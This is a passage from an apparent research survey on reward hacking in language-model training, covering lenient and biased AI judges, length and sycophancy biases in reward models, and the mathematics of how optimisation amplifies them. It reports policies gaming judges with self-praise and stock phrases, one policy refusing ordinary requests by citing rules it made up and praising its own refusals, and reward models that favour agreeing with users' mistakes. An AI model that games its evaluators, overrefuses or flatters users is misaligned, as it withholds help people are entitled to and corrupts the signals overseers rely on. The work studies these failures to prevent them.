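| Judge | Medical: wrongly passed | Medical: wrongly failed | Science: wrongly passed | Science: wrongly failed |
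|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

Judges that compare answers with a reference mostly lean the same way, according to Gupta and Joshi.

To see how a lenient judge affects training, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last check and measured the share that all three frontier models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

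The scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising throughout training, while the scores the frontier models gave levelled off. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's typical mistakes were passing a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one, and crediting a claim that the response never stated. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

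The 10.3% in the table and the 65% from training are not directly comparable, because the first is the error rate among all criteria and the second is the error rate among new credits only. Part of the rise may also come from the policy running out of real improvements to make. The judge itself never changed, but a test on the original policy's responses could not have shown how many of the later gains would be false.

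The static test did correctly predict which of the two judges would train the better policy. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that static accuracy is a coarse predictor of this kind. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and used a group of models as their standard of correctness, though that group agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

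### Biases planted in a judge

Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to say which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. Their reward was

r = J + 0.5·b

where J is an ordinary judge's rubric score and b is 1 if the response has a chosen trait and 0 otherwise. There were four traits: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a fixed format. The researchers tried each on an instruction-following dataset and a medical one, which made eight runs, all with Qwen3-4B as the policy. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the trait had passed set thresholds.

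| Dataset | Rewarded trait | Exploited from step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Blessings | never | – |
| Medical | Fixed format | never | – |

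The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, is the odds that a successful response has the trait divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. Self-praise had a low ratio because it appeared mostly in poor responses, so the ordinary part of the reward discouraged it and the policy took longer to discover the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two unexploited traits were too rare for the policy to find in time. The model's ability to produce a trait also mattered. Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other traits, and exploitation of the format grew slowly once it began.

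All eight planted biases added the same 0.5 to the score, so they would have looked equally serious in a static test of how much each trait adds. Predicting the outcome also requires knowing how often the policy produces each trait and whether the trait tends to appear in good or bad responses.

Rewarding self-praise clearly harmed performance on the medical task. The policy trained with this bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from a starting score of 42.8, while the policy trained without a planted bias reached 47.4. The harm was less clear on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an AI judge, where the instruction-following policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 and the unbiased run scored 8.5. The experiments used simple biases and a small policy, so the step counts shouldn't be generalised.

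### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge is harder to fool if it reasons before giving a score. The standard of correctness was a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of those had also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps.

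Nearly all the policies ended with close to the maximum score from the judge they trained against. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set (100 would be perfect) and the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies late in training.

| Small judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
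| 8B, reasoning, never shown gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Training with the judge that had the best agreement produced bad policies, while training with the one that had the worst agreement produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. Agreement on a fixed set of ordinary responses is evidently a poor predictor of how a judge will score the unusual responses that a policy finds during training.

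The high scores were misleading too. When Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, they found it refusing ordinary requests, citing rules it had made up, and adding text that praised the refusal. gpt-oss-120b also gave these outputs high scores, although the policy had never trained against it. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn about this specific trick didn't help. The 4B judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and probably picked up the same weakness.

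That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 also overrated the outputs, and it had no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy won 89.6% of its comparisons in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, more than Gemini 2.5. The policies built on the two other base models won less often. A stronger judge is therefore an unreliable check on a weaker one unless someone also reads the outputs.

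### Human and AI feedback compared

A developer can give an AI judge an identically worded principle for every label, while human raters interpret their instructions differently. But AI judges aren't perfectly consistent either. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), judges changed some of their verdicts when they were given exactly the same input again, even with random sampling turned off. One judge changed about 2.9% of its verdicts.

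This consistency also means that a judge's bias affects every label. In the earlier example, the raters' distress affected only a fifth of the labels and produced a reward gap of 0.12. If a single judge with the same leaning supplies all the labels, an even choice becomes a 65% preference and the gap grows to 0.62. Panels of judges help less than their size suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

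People also share errors, as the readers who approved persuasive wrong answers did, but an AI judge's errors are easier to look for. A developer can give it the same pair of answers again with the order reversed or the padding removed, and the first judgment won't affect the second.

An AI judge's errors may also be easier to correct than errors in human labels. Bai and colleagues reworded some of their principles to discourage overreaction, and the policy's behaviour seemed to improve, though they judged this only informally. Their comparison model still relied on the old human labels, and they suspected that the crowdworkers' preference for evasive answers was making it evasive.

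## What reward models learn from biased comparisons

Anthropic's models became evasive because the crowdworkers who labeled their training data preferred evasive answers. A reward model can also learn a preference that none of its raters had, if some other feature of the answers predicts the raters' choices as well as quality does.

### Two rewards that fit the same choices

Suppose a dataset has four pairs of answers. Raters always choose the correct one, which happens to be 50 words longer each time.

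| Pair | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct, 120 words | Wrong, 70 words |
| 2 | Correct, 90 words | Wrong, 40 words |
| 3 | Correct, 200 words | Wrong, 150 words |
| 4 | Correct, 60 words | Wrong, 10 words |

Suppose that in every comparison the chosen answer is correct and 50 words longer than the rejected answer, which is wrong. One reward function could give 3 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, while another could give 0.06 points per word regardless of correctness. Both score every chosen answer 3 points higher than the rejected one, so under the Bradley–Terry formula both give each recorded choice a probability of about 95%. They therefore have the same training loss, as does any weighted average of the two.

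The two rewards rank a fifth pair differently. In this pair, the correct answer has 50 words and the wrong one has 150. The first reward still gives the correct answer a 95% chance of being chosen. The second scores it 6 points below the wrong answer, which makes its chance about 0.2%. Averaging the two rewards makes its chance 18%.

Nothing in the four pairs steers training towards the first reward. Suppose the model learns one weight for correctness and one for length, measured in units of 50 words, and both weights start at zero. The two answers in each pair then differ by exactly 1 on both features, so each training step raises both weights by the same amount. Training therefore produces the equal mix, which gives the wrong answer a higher score in the fifth pair. In a real network, the relative weights depend on how easily it can compute each feature, and length is usually easier to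 compute than correctness.

This is an *identifiability problem*, meaning the data don't determine which reward is right. Four thousand more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, because both rewards would fit those too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that this ambiguity in preference data doesn't depend on sample size in general. A single pair like the fifth would help a lot, because the length-only reward has a loss of about 6 on it, compared with 0.05 on each of the others.

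Real datasets contain some pairs in which the better answer is shorter, so the ambiguity is rarely this complete. According to research described in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), a reward model relies on a surface feature because the chosen answers have more of it on average or because it is correlated with quality. In the experiments in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), noisy labels made the learned rewards generalise worse. Removing the irrelevant features from the input fixed some of the failures, but a developer can't easily remove length from text.

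### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three datasets: human ratings of long answers (WebGPT), Stack Exchange upvotes, and synthetic preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD). For each model, they measured the correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt. They then balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, and retrained the models.

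| Dataset | Longer answer chosen | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.23 between longer and shorter answers. Yet in the reward model trained on their comparisons, length accounted for roughly half of the variation in reward among answers to the same prompt. This seems to be because the model had learned little else, since its accuracy was only six percentage points higher than that of always picking the longer answer.

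Singhal and colleagues also looked at individual training pairs. The reward models gave the two answers in most pairs nearly the same score. When a model scored one answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one, whether or not it was labeled as better. A minority of easy pairs, in which the longer answer was labeled as better, may therefore have shaped the whole reward.

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT but left the model barely better than chance, and on RLCD it hardly changed the correlation. Balancing also shrinks the dataset, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. Training a policy on the original WebGPT reward increased the average length of its answers from 100 to 230 tokens. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained when comparing answers of similar length.

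A reward model trained on newer data still favored elaborate answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained the model from Gemma 2 9B on Skywork v0.2, a public set of about 77,000 comparisons. They tested it on RM-Bench, which presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The model picked the right answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Reweighting the same comparisons raised accuracy to 56.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate, but lowered it to 73.6% when the right answer was. The bias therefore depends heavily on the mix of pairs in the data.

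### An audit of five reward models

The padded mathematics answers in the previous section come from a wider audit by Fein and colleagues. The audit covers three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. One of the Skywork models led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The first two columns of figures show how often each model ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, without and with padding.

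| Reward model | Correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins | Points lost by hedging | Wrong suggestion followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |

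The four newer models penalised padding in this test, but across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, their rewards rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The longer answers may have deserved some of that extra reward. A developer who ran only one of these two tests could conclude that the same model was biased for length or against it, depending on the test.

To test for a bias against hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers. This made the models rank those answers above a flatly stated wrong answer less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The models also usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged, so a policy could earn more reward by sounding sure whether or not it was right.

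To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest. They then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models switched to the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time, even though their original scores indicated that they could tell which answer was right.

A reward model scores each response separately, so it can't favor a response for being shown first or second, as judges do. But the order of the options within a multiple-choice question did affect reward models' accuracy. Moving the correct option between positions A and D on mathematics questions changed the models' accuracy, with a standard deviation across positions of 8 to 28 points.

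The last bias concerns the style of particular language models. For 4,800 chat answers, the researchers calculated the probability each of ten language models assigned to the text, relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was weak, about 0.1 in either direction, but all five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The two reward models built on Llama 8B favoured Qwen2.5's style more than that of their own base model, so familiarity doesn't fully explain the preference. Some of the correlation may also reflect the quality of the answers rather than their style. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tends to assign higher probability to good answers, even a perfect reward model would show some correlation.

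### Removing a bias from the model's activations

Fein and colleagues also tried a correction that doesn't require retraining. Just before its output layer, a reward model represents the response as a long list of numbers, h. To find the part of h that encodes hedging, they averaged h over hedged answers, averaged it over the same answers without the hedge, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference gives a direction p, which they removed from each response's representation:

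h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how strongly the response has the feature, and α sets how much of the feature to remove (1 in most of the experiments). If the output layer is linear, with r = u·h for a fixed list of weights u, the corrected reward is r − α(p·h)(u·p), so each response's reward changes in proportion to how much of the feature it has.

The correction worked well for hedging, where the average loss of 22.6 points fell to nearly zero. It also worked for length in most models. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on padded answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and only the Skywork Llama model showed no significant change. With DeBERTa, the correction removed the advantage of padding, but the model then ranked the right answer first less than half the time, because its earlier accuracy on padded answers had come from their length. The effect of option order was harder to correct,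 and in the multiple-choice test it shrank significantly for only three of the five models.

The length correction had small side effects. It lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

The correction worked poorly for sycophancy. On one benchmark, it reduced how often the larger Skywork Qwen model followed wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often the model accepted a user's correct answer after getting the question wrong itself, from 57.0% to 16.8%. This may be because deserved and undeserved agreement share a direction in h, so subtracting that direction, as the formula does, penalises both. On mathematics questions, the Allen Institute model followed wrong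 suggestions more often than before the correction. Fein and colleagues expect a single direction to fail for model style as well, because style is hard to separate from content.

### What the pretrained model contributes

When comparisons don't determine which answer a reward model should prefer, its preference can come from the language model it was built on, which has tendencies of its own. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the rewards the models gave to words from two lists compiled by psychologists. One list was about *agency*, or individual achievement ("success", "freedom"), and the other was about *communion*, or relationships ("love", "friends").

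Across 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the *worst* thing. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. In one pair of reward models from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, the Gemma version gave its top scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

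The researchers found the same split in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to these words before any instruction tuning. To rule out differences in later training, they trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. On Skywork v0.2, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stabilised about a third of the way through training. On another dataset, the two became close after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built on Qwen remained far from both.

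Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, so this is a bias only in the sense that the raters didn't choose it. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the controlled runs used models of only two to three billion parameters. Still, two models with the same raters differed, so developers can't attribute everything in a reward model to its raters.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO fits an implicit reward, β·log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)), to the comparisons. This reward can pick up surface features in the same way, and these then enter the policy directly.

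Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the hh-rlhf dataset, where chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained model's answers were about twice as long as either. Weaker KL penalties made them even longer.

The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset. On the policy's own new answers, which were much longer on average, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward. A check on the original comparisons would therefore have missed the bias. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that weaker models extrapolated along length much more than stronger ones.

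The bias can also pass into new data if developers use the implicit reward to label further comparisons. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the answers labeled as preferred in this way were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, there was almost no difference in length between preferred and rejected answers.

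It is less clear whether implicit rewards are generally worse than explicit ones. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found implicit rewards consistently less accurate. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds from six language models on the same data. The implicit rewards usually did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test answers. An explicit reward model scores its internal representation of the whole answer, which may be similar for two paraphrases. An implicit reward adds up the log probabilities of particular tokens, so training can raise the reward for one wording while leaving the reward for another unchanged or even lowering it. On mathematics and code, which the training data didn't focus on, the implicit rewards did as well as the explicit ones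 or better.

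## How optimisation turns a reward bias into behaviour

A reward that slightly favours agreement may change a policy a little or a lot, depending largely on how strongly training optimises the reward and how often the policy already agrees. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, so a short calculation gives the size of the change for an idealised training run.

### When a trait becomes more common

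The exact solution reweights the base policy's responses according to their reward:

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the average of the weight e^(r/β) over the base policy's responses.

Let g be any trait of a response, for example 1 if it endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The new policy's average of g is E_base[g · e^(r/β)] / Z. Subtracting the base policy's average gives

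change in g = (E_base[g · e^(r/β)] − E_base[g] · E_base[e^(r/β)]) / Z = Cov_base(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

Z is always positive, so the trait becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the weight among the base policy's own responses. This is the central theorem of Shapira and colleagues, and it holds for any trait, including length or a favourite phrase. The trait only has to appear more often in responses with high weights, even if something else earned the reward.

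For a trait that a response either has or lacks, let p be the share of base responses that have it. Let m₁ be the average weight of the responses with the trait and m₀ the average weight of those without. Then

new odds of the trait = p/(1 − p) · m₁/m₀

change in its share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

When optimisation is weak, β is large and e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The share of responses with the trait, p, then changes by about p(1 − p)Δ/β, where the reward gap Δ is the mean reward of responses with the trait minus the mean reward of those without it. Weak optimisation therefore makes the trait more common if Δ is positive and less common if Δ is negative.

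### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards equals the log-odds that raters choose the first over the second. Shapira and colleagues average this over all mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. The result is the reward gap:

Δ = average of log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the chance that raters choose the agreeing response

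The average log-odds can be negative even when raters usually choose the agreeing response, so the overall win rate is not enough to predict the effect of training. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 65% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win once in 500 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 58.5% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.62 − 0.1 × 6.21, or about −0.06. Weak optimisation would therefore make agreement slightly rarer.

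The equation also assumes unlimited data and choices that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the average log-odds are +0.32 but the fitted reward has a gap of −0.07. They also derive a bound on how far the gap can fall below the average log-odds. If every probability on mixed pairs is between 20% and 80%, and the fitted probabilities are wrong by 5 percentage points on average, the shortfall is at most 0.31.

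### A worked example

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time on every mixed pair. The reward gap is log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. Suppose also that 30% of the base policy's answers agree, and that rewards are constant within each group. Then m₁/m₀ is e^(0.49/β), which is the same as the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β:

new odds = (0.30/0.70) · (0.62/0.38)^(1/β)

| Optimisation | Answers that agree |
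|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 30% |
| β = 1 | 41% |
| β = 0.5 | 53% |
| β = 0.25 | 75% |
| Best-of-4 | 76% |

Training multiplies the base odds by the raters' odds once at β = 1 and four times at β = 0.25. At β = 0.25, three-quarters of the answers agree, although no rater had more than a mild preference. If the base policy had agreed half the time, β = 1 would have matched the raters' own rate of 62%, and any smaller β would have given a higher rate.

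Smaller biases grow in the same way. The distressed raters in the earlier example preferred comfort 53% of the time. If half the base policy's replies are comforting, optimising against that preference with β = 0.25 raises the share to 62%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk sketch this route from a rater's state to a model's behaviour, but do not measure the size of the effect in a real system.

Best-of-4 chooses a correction only if all four samples are corrections, so the chosen answer agrees with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A reward gap of 0.01 would give the same figure, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers. Shapira and colleagues' general result for best-of-N replaces the exponential weight with a power of the answer's rank:

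change in g = N · Cov_base(g, U^(N−1))

Here U is the share of base responses that score no higher than the one in question.

The 76% figure depends heavily on rewards being constant within each group. If other qualities of the answers instead spread the rewards in each group along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, good corrections often outscore mediocre agreement, and best-of-4 picks an agreeing answer only about 41% of the time. The other rows of the table don't change, because an equal spread multiplies m₁ and m₀ by the same factor.

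### Rare answers with high rewards

If the spread of rewards differs between the groups, stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1. Of the corrections, 19 in 20 have a reward of 0, and one in 20 is excellent and has a reward of 3. The average reward is 0.85 higher for agreement, and at β = 1 agreement rises from 30% to 37%. But at β = 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, it falls to 13%. Each excellent correction then has a weight of e⁶, or about 403, compared with 7.4 for an agreeing answer, which more than makes up for their rarity.

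The opposite case is more worrying. If corrections always earn 1, while agreeing answers earn 3 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise, the average reward gap is −0.85. At β = 1 agreement falls to 24%, but at β = 0.5 it rises to 55%. A developer who checked only the average rewards would expect training to reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues' persuasive endorsements of misconceptions show that agreeing answers with unusually high rewards do exist.

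The factor p(1 − p) in the formula also limits the change. If the base policy never shows a trait, no reward can produce it, because the exact solution only reweights responses that the base policy might give. If one answer in 1,000 agrees with the user, the worked example's bias at β = 0.25 raises that to only about seven in 1,000. A biased reward therefore has little effect on a base policy that reliably gives the right answer whatever the user believes.

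### Tests of the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models then scored all 128 responses.

The agreeing responses had a higher average reward than the correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so the rewards favoured correction on most prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The two instructions may also have changed the responses' tone and length, which the researchers didn't control, so some of the measured differences in reward may come from style.

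They then sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to another model's ordinary responses. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on those with a negative gap. This direction was expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the gap was measured on responses that a different model had been instructed to write, and it still predicted how selection would affect ordinary responses. A version of the second model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before that training, though one pair of models is weak evidence about training in general.

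The theorem compares the start of an idealised run with its end. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a similar rule for each step of a real one:

change in g over one update = Cov(g, ω)

Here ω is the factor by which the update changes a response's probability, and the covariance is taken over the policy's responses before the update. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

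Soubki and colleagues tested the rule by training a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on four-option arithmetic questions. Most runs added a hint to each prompt, such as "Another person suggested D". The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and a control run had no hint. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

After 100 updates, the models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a test. Wrong hints hardly influenced the models trained with less accurate hints or none. The sum of the covariances over the whole run matched the measured change to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the wrong hint.

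The reward in this experiment was always accurate. Many correct answers followed the hint, so training also reinforced following the hint, and the model kept doing so when the hints were wrong. Training with a perfect verifier can therefore produce a sycophantic model if agreeing with the user usually gives the correct answer in the training data.

The rule can explain a change only after it has happened, because ω depends on the policy after the update. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model while it trained on school mathematics. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively generally became less active, but the initial correlation didn't predict the size of the change. Most of the features levelled off after three to five of the 20 updates,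 while the model's accuracy kept improving.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait.

### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

A developer who can't remove the bias from the ratings could try to cancel it in the reward. Shapira and colleagues look for the least disruptive way to do this. From all policies that endorse false beliefs no more often than the base policy does, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would give. The developer can reach it by subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward of each response that endorses a false belief.

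The penalty multiplies m₁ by e^(−λ/β) and leaves m₀ unchanged. Agreement stays at its original level when the two are equal:

e^(−λ/β) · m₁ = m₀, so λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training wouldn't increase agreement, so λ is zero. In the worked example, λ equals the reward gap, 0.49, at every β. When rewards vary within the groups, λ may depend on β. In the example with rare, highly rewarded agreement, no penalty is needed at β = 1, but at β = 0.5 λ has to be about 0.53. A developer who strengthens the optimisation may therefore have to recalculate the penalty.

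The penalty lowers the reward of every answer that agrees with the user by the same amount for a given prompt, so training can still favour a clear one over a muddled one. It doesn't change the rewards of corrections. This makes it less disruptive than discarding the reward model or stopping training early. But it only prevents agreement from increasing, so in the worked example the policy would still agree with the user's mistake 30% of the time.

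The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training and to identify which prompts contain a false belief. If it applied to every prompt, it would also penalise agreement with users who are right. Users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and a detector may not reliably distinguish a neutral reply from a soft endorsement. Under optimisation, the policy may learn to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses. Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps average agreement across those prompts from rising, though it may still rise on some of them.

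They didn't train a model with either version, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. This result supports the basic idea, but training gives a policy many more chances to exploit the detector's mistakes than best-of-N does.

### When little of a bias reaches the policy

Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, conclude that reinforcement learning weakens a reward model's biases instead of amplifying them. They were developing a way for outsiders to detect whether a company trains on its users' private documents. They placed a marker in the document in 1% of the training examples, and simulated feedback on these examples slightly favoured answers containing an odd string, such as a run of random capital letters.

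The reward model learned the association. The marker raised its score for answers containing the string by 0.48 on a question-answering dataset and 0.53 on a meeting-summary dataset. In the trained policy, the marker raised the string's log-probability by only 0.08 and 0.12, respectively. These increases are 17% and 23% of the reward model's, and Chen and colleagues describe these percentages as the share of the reward model's bias that reached the policy.

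This ratio compares quantities with different units. In the exact solution, a reward difference of Δ changes the relative log-probability of two responses by Δ/β, so the ratio would be 100% at β = 1 and 400% at β = 0.25. A ratio of 17% to 23% would require a β between about 4 and 6, but Chen and colleagues used KL weights of 0.01 and 0.04. With a weight of 0.04, a reward difference of 0.48 should eventually change the log-probability by about 12, not 0.08. The comparison is rough, partly because GRPO rescales the rewards, but these two figures differ by a factor of about 150.

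With KL weights this small, training probably ended long before the policy got near the exact solution, although Chen and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty held the policy back. The policy went through the data only once, and 99% of the examples had no marker. The model was also unlikely to produce the string unprompted, so Chen and colleagues added an explicit instruction to the marked prompts. When they put the marker in only 0.1% of examples, the effect almost disappeared.

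The policy still picked up some of the bias, since the marker made the string about 8% to 13% more likely. The effect varied between training runs. Chen and colleagues trained 100 policies on each dataset, half of them on the marked documents. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the other half, their test correctly flagged 67% of the policies trained on marked documents in one dataset and 60% in the other. The rest were hard to distinguish from policies trained without those documents.

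The arithmetic experiment is at the opposite extreme, because most of its training runs had a hint in every prompt and the model could easily follow it, so 100 updates were enough for the habit to become dominant. A bias in favour of agreement is closer to this case than to the secret string, because users often express opinions and most chatbots already agree with some of them. With a KL weight of 0.04, more than 99.99% of answers agree with the user in the exact solution for the worked example. How far a real policy moves towards that solution depends on how long it trains and how often it produces the rewarded trait.

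### When proxy reward rises and true reward falls

The same calculation explains why too much optimisation can make a model worse overall. As 1/β increases, the policy's average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and proxy reward across its current responses. This covariance is usually positive at first, because the policy still gives some plainly bad answers that score low on both rewards. Once those are gone, the remaining differences in proxy reward may come mostly from the proxy's errors. If the covariance becomes negative, further training lowers the true reward while the proxy reward keeps rising.

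Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed reward model as the true reward and trained proxy reward models on comparisons it labelled. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the true reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, then declined.

Researchers have since reproduced the pattern in very different settings. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a model small enough to compute every quantity exactly. Its proxy gives high rewards to poor outputs that are rare at first. As β shrinks, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67, then drops to 0.40 at β = 0.05. Best-of-N peaks at 0.68, then falls further, towards 0.10, as it comes to select one overrated output almost every time.

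The true reward doesn't always rise at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy reward that depended on surface features. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, and the model's responses grew to the token limit.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model, also deteriorate as the policy moves far from the base policy. It also reports that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but that each round helps less than the one before.

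Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

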